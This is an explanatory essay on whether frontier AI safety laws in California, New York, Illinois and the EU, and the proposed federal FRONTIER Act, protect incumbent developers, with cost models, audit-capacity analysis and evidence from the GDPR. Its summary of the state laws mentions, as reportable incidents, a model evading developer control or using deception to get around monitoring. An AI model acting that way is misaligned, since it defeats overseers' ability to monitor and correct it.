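# How AI safety duties can protect incumbents, and whether capability-based thresholds avoid it

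## What AI safety duties require and whom they cover

AI safety duties are legal obligations on the companies that develop the most capable AI models. These companies must look for ways their models could cause severe harm, write down how they will prevent it, and report safety incidents. The European Union enacted such duties in its AI Act of 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have followed since 2025. Critics say the duties shut out new competitors and so protect the companies that already lead the field. Whether they do depends on what a law requires and which companies it covers.

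Most of these duties are ex ante, meaning they apply before any harm has occurred. From January 2027, a company that releases a new frontier model in New York must publish a report on it no later than the release. Ex post liability is legal responsibility that arises after harm. Someone who blames an AI system for an injury can sue a company that developed, modified or used it. Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026 according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), such a defendant cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A fine for a missing report is still part of the ex ante regime, because the state can impose it without showing that anyone was harmed.

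The timing matters for competition because a developer starts paying for ex ante duties before its first sale. An incumbent is a company already established among the leading AI developers or in the markets they sell to. An entrant is a company trying to start competing with incumbents. A barrier to entry is a cost or delay that an entrant must bear but that incumbents avoid, have already borne or can spread over more sales. A duty can therefore be expensive without being a barrier. If complying costs every developer the same share of its sales, and each must pay again for every new model, the duty makes AI more expensive without favouring anyone.

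### The duties in plain words

The three state laws address what they call catastrophic risk. California defines this, in the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. An incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The EU's rules also cover violations of fundamental rights and harm to the environment, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

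Large developers' central duty is to publish a safety framework describing how they decide that a model has become dangerous, what they will do then, and how they protect the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) from theft. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that gave the RAISE Act its present form, requires developers to comply with their frameworks as well as publish them. But developers set the thresholds themselves, so a company could write an undemanding framework and still comply with it.

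The state laws in this group require model testing through the developer's framework, and none prescribes a particular test or pass mark. The developer assesses whether its model has capabilities that could lead to catastrophe, reviews the results before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house, and summarises them in a transparency report. The EU AI Act requires model evaluation directly, but its wording is broad and leaves the detail to a voluntary code of practice.

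Incident reports are due after something has gone wrong or nearly has. Under the state laws, reportable incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as weight tampering, weight theft or loss of control that leads to death or injury. An incident is also reportable, even without injury, if a model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased risk.

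Only Illinois requires an outside audit. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent assessor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The assessor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and followed its own framework, but does not certify that a model is safe.

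The strictest duty would be to get government permission before releasing a model, and none of the four laws below requires it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, 2023), a summary of a longer white paper, raised the possibility of licences for deploying frontier models and perhaps for developing them. More recently, a business leaders' group called for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The federal government has already come close to exercising a veto without such a law. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, and how informal negotiations ended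 the restriction within weeks. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate without a current filing on their ownership and contacts, but this is only a registration requirement and doesn't involve any official review of the model.

### Who must comply, as of December 2026

All four laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The state threshold is 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. The state entries below are based on the statutes and a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The EU date comes from Article 113 of the AI Act.

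| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Safety framework; transparency report; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Safety framework; transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours; filing every two years | January 1, 2027 |
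| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Safety framework; transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours; yearly filing; yearly independent audit; whistleblower protection | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP, which the developer can rebut; the European AI Office can designate smaller models | Model evaluation; risk assessment and mitigation; incident reports; cybersecurity | August 2, 2025 |

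In all three states an imminent danger to life shortens the reporting deadline to 24 hours.

Because the state trigger has two parts, an entrant that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP but earns less than $500 million a year need not publish a safety framework or, in Illinois, hire an auditor. It must still provide incident reports and a short transparency report, with items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and it may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also forbid it to silence or punish employees working on safety incidents who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. New York's main penalty clause applies only to large developers and caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A first fine therefore cannot exceed 0.2% of the yearly revenue that brought the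 company under the clause. Because the revenue test includes affiliates, a start-up that a large company controls is treated as large from its first day.

Older accounts of the RAISE Act may describe provisions that have since been replaced. The version the legislature passed in 2025 carried fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, included a compute-cost floor, and covered distilled models, which a developer trains on the outputs of a bigger model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced these provisions with language close to California's.

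Some models already exceed SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, by Maldonado, dates the first crossing to Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* was therefore wrong when it said, after SB 53 was signed in September 2025, that no model exceeded the threshold and that it was several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the threshold in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. Three is probably the minimum, because the state transparency reports need not disclose training compute and outsiders have to estimate it.

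This leaves some doubt about who is covered. Brookings expected California's SB 53 to cover five to eight companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. CSIS expected it to cover two, xAI and OpenAI. New York and Illinois must publish lists of the large developers that file with them, which should narrow the range of estimates during 2027. California is still deciding how to implement its law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) discusses those choices.

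No federal statute overrides these state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement as the main attempts so far to do so. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that also sets thresholds based on size, is still under revision. Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law would also bind only the largest developers.

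### Three claims in one complaint

People who say that safety duties protect incumbents may be making any of three claims, and each can be true while the others are false.

One argument is that safety duties cost entrants proportionally more than incumbents. A $5 million audit would take 1% of revenue from a company with sales of $500 million, but 0.01% from one with sales of $50 billion. Matt Schruers, chief executive of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for tech companies, told a panel that inconsistent state requirements could weigh especially on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His colleague Megan Stokes made the same point about startups in CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Anderljung and colleagues dispute that frontier rules would have this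 effect. They argued that a frontier model was likely to cost upwards of hundreds of millions of dollars in compute, so the rules would apply to a handful of well-resourced companies and hardly affect anyone else.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Schruers and Stokes were complaining about a patchwork that includes rules on chatbots and age verification, which small firms do face, so their remarks are weak evidence about a duty that begins at 10^26 FLOP and $500 million. Such a duty could still affect smaller firms indirectly. Brookings reports that some venture capital investors expect companies below the threshold to face pressure to meet the same standards.

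Maldonado argues on technical grounds that size is a poor proxy for danger. Training methods keep getting more efficient, distillation passes much of a large model's behaviour to a small one, and newer reasoning models use much of their compute after training, when answering questions. Two models with identical capabilities may therefore fall under different rules. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill, warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones it targeted, or more so. A year later he signed SB 53, which also has a size-based threshold.

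Anderljung and colleagues said that models trained with far more compute than any before them were the most likely to have dangerous capabilities. They also said that nobody can reliably predict a new model's capabilities without intensive testing. This helps the case for using a compute threshold as a first filter, because a developer can count training operations before it knows what the model can do. However, it doesn't show that models below the threshold are safe.

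The last claim is that exemptions for large incumbents make their advantage lasting. The clearest example would be a legacy exemption, which spares companies or products already present when a law takes effect. The claim does not fit the state laws well, because the heaviest duties fall on the largest developers, and New York's listed exceptions go to academic research and a public computing consortium. A September 2026 newsletter essay, amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, makes the closest argument, but it attributes the privilege to a shortage of licensed assessors rather than to any exemption. Ramzanali and Lenhart worry that large technology companies' hold on cloud computing, data and distribution could make their dominance last, and they want competition rules alongside safety rules. Brookings views SB 53 more favourably, arguing that the law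 levels the playing field by making binding what the major companies already claim to do.

The three claims need different remedies. A capability-based threshold, which applies duties when a model can do a specified dangerous thing, addresses the complaint about proxies, but it does not make audits cheaper for small firms. It could even raise costs for entrants. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue is now exempt from most duties. Under a capability-based threshold, it would have to pay for tests to find out whether its model was dangerous, and it would take on those duties as soon as the model proved to be.

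### Entrenchment and capture

Entrenchment occurs when a rule makes incumbents harder to displace than they would be without it. Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape a rule, or how officials enforce it, for their own benefit. Critics of AI laws often allege both together, but either can occur alone.

The Illinois audit requirement shows how a rule might protect incumbents even if nobody lobbied for that outcome. Latham & Watkins expect few qualified assessors at first, because financial auditors lack expertise in AI safety and AI safety researchers lack audit experience. Suppose six firms qualify in 2028 and the biggest developers book them early. A company whose revenue then passes $500 million comes under the audit requirement 90 days after it meets the criteria for coverage, and it may have to pay a premium or wait for an auditor.

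Company influence can also weaken safety duties. CSIS reports that drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act at some stage required outside evaluation, and that the requirement was removed from both amid industry opposition. If this was capture, it made the laws less demanding for all developers, including entrants, and any harm was to public safety.

The familiar accusation is the opposite, that incumbents ask for regulation to burden their rivals. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a polemical newsletter essay, makes this accusation against the AI industry after OpenAI's call in September 2026 for mandatory national safety rules. The essay cites the Meat Inspection Act of 1906 as a precedent. The large Chicago packers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to them, and in 1906 they got the Treasury to keep paying for inspectors while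 compliance requirements spread to smaller competitors. Taken at face value, this was both capture and entrenchment. But the packers' motives are not evidence of whether the meat was clean. Likewise, testing is better than a list of who gains from regulation for finding out whether Anthropic's Mythos model can find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, as reported in April 2026.

Anderljung and colleagues handled their conflict of interest sensibly. The white paper behind their summary had co-authors at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and they told readers that suspicion about this was healthy and invited them to check the arguments. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 deserves similar scrutiny. The company noted that the law largely matched what it already did. A cost that an incumbent has already paid can be a barrier to entry for new firms, so the endorsement is consistent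 with self-interest. One would also expect it from a company that adopted those practices because it believed in them.

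## Working out what a safety duty costs an entrant

A new company that wants to match Anthropic's safety practices must write a framework, protect its model weights from theft, and hire people who can test for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic already employs such people. The newcomer's disadvantage depends on how the cost changes with a company's size, so it helps to count yearly fixed costs, costs per model, costs that grow with sales, and delay separately.

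### How each cost behaves

Yearly fixed costs stay the same however much a company sells. Under the Illinois law, they include the audit, the yearly filing and the staff who keep the framework up to date. They favour large companies because they take up a smaller share of a large company's revenue.

Some costs recur with each model release, including capability tests, the transparency report and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. An incumbent that releases eight models a year pays these costs eight times, but it usually earns more from each model than a newcomer does, and it can reuse tests that the newcomer has to build. These costs probably favour large companies too, though less than fixed costs do.

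Some costs, such as screening users' requests for misuse and investigating incidents, grow with sales. These costs favour no company if each pays the same share of its revenue.

Delay is the time a developer waits to release a finished model. It favours companies that have other models to sell in the meantime. None of the four laws makes a developer wait for official approval, so delay matters most to a drafter considering licences or an audit that a developer must pass before release.

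The yearly total is then:

*C* = *F* + *nM* + *sR* + *wB* × *d*/365

*F* is the fixed cost, *n* the number of models and *M* the cost of each. Duties that grow with sales take a share *s* of revenue *R*. *B* is the yearly development budget, *d* the number of days of waiting, and *w* the fraction of spending that the wait wastes. If engineers can start on the next model while the previous one waits, *w* is well below 1.

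### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose a duty has a fixed cost of $20 million a year, and a separate rule makes developers wait 30 days before each release.

| Comparison | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million against $50 billion in revenue | 0.04% | Burden on an incumbent |
| $20 million against $50 million in revenue | 40% | Burden on a small company that lives on its sales |
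| $20 million against a $1 billion development budget | 2% | Burden on a lab that lives on investors' money |
| 30 days of spending at $1 billion a year | About $82 million | The most development spending that the wait could waste |

The revenue comparisons show economies of scale. The small company spends a thousand times as large a share of its revenue on the same work, and it might not survive if sales were its only income. But a lab that has yet to launch a product has no revenue and is funded by investors, so its development budget is a better yardstick. The duty costs about a week's worth of that budget, which is unlikely to decide whether anyone founds the company.

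The 2% figure is for a lab with $1 billion to spend. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, note that 10^26 training operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023 and that the price keeps falling as computing gets cheaper. A lab with a $100 million budget may therefore be able to cross the compute threshold, and the same duty would cost it 20% of that budget.

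Waiting costs four times as much as the fixed duty in this example. The $82 million figure assumes the lab gets nothing from a month's spending. If the wait wastes only a quarter of that spending, the loss is about $21 million, close to the fixed cost. Neither figure includes customers lost to competitors during the wait. The incumbent can lose customers that way too, but it takes in about $4.1 billion over the same 30 days from models already on sale.

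The state laws exempt developers with revenue of $500 million or less from their costliest duties, so the 40% case does not arise under them. For a company just over that threshold, the $20 million would be 4% of revenue.

### Why an incumbent might welcome a cost

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can profit from a cost it also has to pay. Anything that makes smaller rivals' products more expensive, or drives some of those rivals out, lets a dominant company charge more. It gains if the price it can get for its current output rises by more than its own average cost.

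In the worked example, the fixed duty costs the incumbent 4 cents for every $100 of sales. If weaker competition lets it charge 10 cents more per $100 without losing customers, it gains a net 6 cents, or $30 million a year on $50 billion of sales. Salop and Scheffman pointed out that, unlike selling at a loss to ruin a competitor, raising a competitor's costs can be profitable immediately and works even if the competitor stays in business.

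A cost that grows with sales makes each additional customer more expensive for a rival to serve, so it directly raises the rival's prices. A fixed cost doesn't have this effect, so it helps the incumbent only if it deters a rival from entering the market or forces one to leave. The same is largely true of a delay before a company's first product.

The theory explains why an incumbent could benefit from a safety duty, but it can benefit only if the duty costs its rivals more per sale and those rivals are the ones that hold its prices down. Anthropic's prices probably depend far more on OpenAI and Google than on a lab without a product, and a $20 million duty is trivial for all three. Under the state laws, a rival below the revenue threshold also pays less.

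### What anyone has measured

The $20 million is a placeholder, and little published evidence exists to replace it. There seems to be no public estimate, with its method explained, of developers' costs under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. O'Keefe and Frazier's review of regulatory costs discusses SB 53 and the EU AI Act but gives no cost figures for either, though it does for other laws, including $55 billion in initial compliance costs for California's privacy act. Legislative cost analyses may not help, because they often count what a law costs the state. For an early version of AB 1064, a California bill on children's chatbots that Newsom vetoed in 2025, analysts estimated that the state would spend $7.5 million to $15 million a year running a new standards board.

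The best-known estimates of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act concern "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. They date from 2021, before the Act had any rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission, which was proposing the law, paid for a study by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. They estimated the time each requirement would take and multiplied it by wage rates. For a system that cost €170,000 to develop, they put compliance at about €29,000, or 17%.

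In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation used the CEPS study to project that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and a small company deploying one high-risk system up to €400,000. The Center is part of a think tank that receives funding from technology companies. CEPS researchers, defending their own study, replied that the study's 17% figure applied only to a company that met none of the requirements already, and that most AI systems would not count as high-risk.

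That reply is a fair criticism of the total, but a newcomer may still have to pay the full cost. Subtracting the cost of what companies already do lowers the average mainly because established companies already do so much. Even an accurate average would therefore be a poor guide to the competitive effect.

A legislature could get better numbers by asking developers, who have had to comply with SB 53 since January 2026 and should know how many hours and how much in outside fees it has taken. It could usefully ask what they would have spent without the law, and how the rest divides among fixed costs, costs per model, costs that grow with sales, and the cost of delay. Incumbents have reasons to overstate or understate these costs, so a regulator would want to see invoices.

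### When assessors are scarce

An audit requirement burdens a developer beyond the fee if it can't find an auditor. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes sudden demand for a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits: METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. An article in Fortune (2026) adds that most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies that build the models. A new audit firm would therefore have to hire many of its staff from the companies it would audit.

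Waits for audits grow long well before demand exceeds supply. In the simplest queueing model, one team takes an average of 30 days per audit and requests arrive at random. If the team is busy for a fraction *u* of the time, the average wait is 30 × *u*/(1 − *u*) days. That is 30 days if the team is busy half the time and 270 days if it is busy 90% of the time. Real waits should be shorter because several teams can share the work and developers can book ahead, although an entrant may not know when to book if it can't tell when its revenue will cross the threshold.

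The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with part of this problem. It would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. The duty would start a year after the department licenses the first IVO with room for a client, so no developer would have to hire an IVO before one exists. However, that one licence would start the year for every developer in the tier, even if the IVO had room for only one of them. A company that reached the tier later would have 90 days to hire an IVO, however busy the IVOs were.

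The bill does less for companies in the next tier down, which an entrant would reach first. These developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The auditor would not need a licence, so developers would have more auditors to choose from. But they would have to hire one within a year of enactment or 90 days of meeting the thresholds, whichever is later, even if few auditors are available. Fines can reach $1 million per violation per day, so a company that hired an auditor 60 days late could owe $60 million. The company would only have to sign the contract by the deadline, and the audit requirement would not stop it from releasing models in the meantime.

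Each year the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report on how many IVOs have licences, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out and how independent they are. The provision is sensible, but it covers only licensed IVOs, so it could miss the auditors that smaller developers rely on. The first report would also be due a year after enactment, at the same time as the first audit deadline. A simple amendment would suspend the deadline for any developer that can show it approached every qualified auditor and none had capacity.

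The bill should help the supply of verification by letting IVOs subcontract specialised work and protecting them from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for this form of oversight, argues that competing verifiers would improve their methods faster than a statute could. But an IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected and it had not flagged the weakness. This gives IVOs a good reason to be thorough, but it may also lead them to prefer clients whose systems they already know, which would put entrants at a disadvantage.

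Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the bill's preemption clause, so the bill might at least save developers from paying for overlapping audits and reports. Those savings would not come soon. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November.

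### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed closer and more labour-intensive assessment. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models.

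Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for doing this. A test just before public release comes too late if a company has already been using a dangerous model internally. It also reveals little about the company's monitoring or how staff respond to warnings. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument does not depend on who does the evaluating.

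Anthropic gave a team from METR this kind of access on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, and may publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove material in limited categories, such as customer data. METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

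Critics doubt that this amounts to oversight. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people amount to a pilot, and pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

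Others object to METR's funding. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that METR depends on donors with a stake in Anthropic. Protos had not verified the claim. METR says it refuses funding from AI labs, though it accepts free use of their models for testing.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic responds that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess and that METR will publish its results. This addresses some of the objections about independence, and Anthropic can add more people. It does not resolve the objection about authority, because a company that volunteers access can withdraw it. A statute could fix that, and the FRONTIER Act would give IVOs a legal right to a developer's records, systems and staff.

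The immediate problem for an entrant is that embedding evaluators in other companies leaves fewer for it to hire. Placing six at each of five companies would take thirty, and critics already call six too few. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. This may eventually train more assessors than Anthropic needs, which would benefit everyone, but until then a start-up looking for an auditor has to compete with that budget. Salop and Scheffman's theory also applies here, because a company that buys a scarce input raises the input's price for rivals, whether or not it means to.

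Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation. If each developer hires its own evaluators, the expense is largely a fixed cost, which favours large companies. A levy on all covered developers in proportion to revenue would make the cost grow with sales, and evaluators would not depend on the companies they assess for their fees. Someone, probably a public body, would then have to assign evaluators to companies, which could create a queue of its own.

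### Letting AI do the compliance work

O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, argue that much of this cost will fall as AI improves. They expect AI agents to run safety tests, look for weaknesses in other models, compile transparency reports and track changes in the law. Certain kinds of red-teaming would still need people, data centres would still need physical security, and better software can't shorten a six-month waiting period. In the formula above, automation reduces *F* and *M* but not a fixed *d*.

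One proposal is that some laws should take effect only once a cheap compliance tool exists, a condition called an automatability trigger. The proposal's example is a bill restricting exports of models that would make it much easier for a novice to engineer a pathogen. Experts currently have to test for this by hand, which may be too expensive for a small company but not for a large one. The bill would take effect only once the Secretary of Commerce found an automated test that every covered company could buy for no more than $10,000 per evaluation. It covers models with more than $10 million of training compute, so each evaluation would cost less than 0.1% of the amount spent on that compute.

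The test would also have to clear no more than 1% of dangerous models and flag no more than 1% of safe ones. Even then, if dangerous models are rare, many of the flagged models could be safe. If 100 in every 10,000 models were dangerous, a test with exactly those error rates would flag 99 dangerous models and 99 safe ones. The developers of those safe models might still need the expensive human experts.

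O'Keefe and Frazier concede a more basic difficulty, which is that the dangerous models may arrive before the tool does. For a law about engineered pathogens, that is a serious risk to accept in exchange for cheaper compliance. They also mention subsidising the tool for smaller labs. Subsidising human testing as well would give entrants much of the same relief without leaving the public unprotected before the tool arrives.

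Automating compliance might not narrow the gap between companies either. The company with the best model can automate its own first, and a single supplier of approved tools could charge what it liked. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest giving companies that build compliance tools early access to restricted AI systems, and approving tools only when several suppliers compete.

### When pressure on incumbents helps entrants

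Safety duties can also make entry easier. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) presents a mathematical model of an incumbent and an entrant that each train a simple predictor, a linear regression. Each company decides how much of its training data to label with the answers that maximize performance and how much to label with the conflicting answers that maximize safety. It aims for the best performance that still meets its own safety minimum. The incumbent's minimum is stricter because the public and regulators watch it more closely. The entrant can compete once its predictor performs at least as well as the incumbent's.

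The main result is that an entrant with no safety minimum needs only a finite amount of data to compete, even against an incumbent with infinite data. The incumbent has to use some safe answers, which limit its performance no matter how much data it has.

When the incumbent has a finite number of data points *N*, the number the entrant needs grows in proportion to *N*^*c*. In settings that resemble language models, *c* falls from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0 as *N* increases. If *c* is 0.75 and the incumbent collects 16 times as much data, the entrant needs only 8 times as much as before.

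The entrant's advantage shrinks quickly if both companies face similar rules. Jagadeesan and colleagues also studied an entrant with its own safety minimum, again facing an incumbent with infinite data. Halving the gap between the two minimums multiplies the data the entrant needs by nearly 8, or by about 15 once the gap is small.

This supports a lighter regime for small companies, but only if the reader accepts that the entrant competes by selling a less safe product. The model also leaves out compliance costs, so it cannot show whether the help to entrants outweighs the harm described earlier. It applies best to rules that make developers give up some performance for safety. SB 53 mostly requires developers to document and report what they do, which takes staff time but doesn't make their AI models less useful, so its effect on entry through this mechanism is probably small.

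### Rules as a credential

An unknown company may also gain from having to prove that its model is safe. Customers can't easily tell how safe a model is, so a cautious bank or hospital will tend to choose a supplier it has heard of. The Fortune article argues that independent verification could become a trusted signal, as financial audits did, and could give insurers a basis for covering AI risks. A good report would then help a newcomer compete with an incumbent's reputation.

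A report's value depends on what the assessor examines. The Illinois audit tests compliance, but a careful customer would also want to know whether the developer's framework is good. Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs would assess that, but only the largest developers would have to hire one. A smaller company might benefit from buying the same assessment voluntarily, if it could find an available IVO.

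Once customers expect such reports, however, an exempt company may need one anyway. According to an article in Lawfare, start-ups dispute that the revenue tests in SB 53 and the RAISE Act free them from higher compliance burdens. Pressure from customers could be one reason, since they can still refuse to buy from an exempt company that has no audit.

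## Testing the claim against industries already regulated

Governments imposed ex ante duties on other industries long before AI, and economists have measured how competition changed afterwards. Two studies of a European privacy law and one of American air pollution rules found effects that critics of AI safety duties would expect. In each study, it is somewhat hard to separate the rule's effect from other changes at the time.

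### What counts as evidence

The signs of entrenchment are fewer entrants, more exits by small companies, or a larger market share for the biggest companies. Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage shares. Four equal companies give an HHI of 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Under the 2010 American merger guidelines, a market above 2,500 counted as highly concentrated.

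Counting companies before and after a law isn't enough to measure the law's effect, because the industry might have changed anyway. Researchers therefore look for a control group of similar companies that the law did not affect. If there is none, they can build a model of the industry and use it to simulate what would have happened without the law.

Even a well-measured fall in entry does not prove that a law was a mistake, because some of the missing products may be ones that lawmakers wanted to keep off the market. The studies below measure effects on entry but leave out the value of better privacy or cleaner air.

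### Websites and apps after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how companies collect and share personal data, became enforceable on 25 May 2018. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. The law also covers foreign companies that target people in the EU, so it is hard to find unaffected companies to use as a control group.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside suppliers that websites use to sell advertising, host videos and count visitors. Their software visited each of more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times during 2018, posing as a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted. Only the first visit to each site came before the deadline.

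A week after the deadline, the average site had cut its suppliers from 14.5 to 12.4, a fall of about 15%. Concentration across all suppliers, measured by the HHI, rose from 146 to 171, or 17%, because sites tended to drop the small ones. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one of them, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Google and Facebook account for the whole increase in concentration. Among the remaining suppliers, it fell by 6%.

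These suppliers lost business because their customers dropped them, which is a different problem from being unable to afford compliance. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a website may prefer a large supplier because it has a better product or seems less of a legal risk. Exempting small AI developers from a safety duty would not win over customers who reason the same way.

By the end of 2018, sites were using as many suppliers as before, and overall concentration was only 0.6% above its starting level. Advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, was still 6.3% more concentrated. The law also created business for some companies, as the use of privacy-compliance suppliers had more than doubled. That small category became far more concentrated, with its HHI rising from 3,825 to 5,985.

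The rebound might mean that the harm to competition was temporary. It might also mean that websites stopped taking the law seriously, since regulators issued few fines in 2018 and none in this industry until the end of 2020. Stricter enforcement could have made the effect last longer. Websites had also been adding suppliers at about 6% a year before the GDPR, so even after returning to the old level, they may have had fewer suppliers than they would have had without the law. The study had no control group, so its one-week result is the most reliable part. Johnson and colleagues also had no data on prices, so they could not tell whether Google used its larger share to charge more.

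The effect on mobile apps looks much bigger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. It estimates that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave and cut the entry of new ones by 47.2%.

The developer of an existing app knows what it earns and will withdraw it if the earnings do not justify the cost of compliance. Someone planning a new app has to guess what it will earn. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as much as entry did, so developers evidently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed. If they could, the higher cost would have deterred only apps that few people wanted. Investors in AI labs may not be much better at predicting success, in which case a costly rule could deter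 a future leader as easily as a future failure.

Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. These answers link the decline to the GDPR more directly than a count of apps does. They probably understate the GDPR's effect, because the survey missed developers who had already given up.

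Still, 47.2% may be too high, because entry averaged about 200,000 apps a quarter until mid-2017 and began to fall well before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues think developers anticipated the law. They point out that entry also halved in Apple's App Store, which a clean-up by Google alone would not explain. A maturing app market, however, would explain the fall in both stores. They also estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, but this depends on a model of how readily people switch to alternatives.

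A large fall in the number of apps doesn't necessarily make the market much more concentrated. The apps that disappeared probably had few users, so the leading apps may have gained little.

### New cement plants after 1990

The rule for new American cement plants is the closest of these cases to a licence for AI models. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require operating permits for existing plants and a much more demanding environmental certification for new ones. The Environmental Protection Agency took 12 years to issue final emission limits for the newly regulated pollutants, so during the 1990s the amendments made plants more expensive to open but barely changed the cost of running them.

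Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, used this gap to estimate the effect on entry. He built a model in which each company considers its competitors' likely actions when deciding whether to enter, expand or close. He then estimated the costs that would explain companies' actual decisions between 1980 and 1999. Finally, he simulated the market once with the entry costs from before the amendments and once with those from after.

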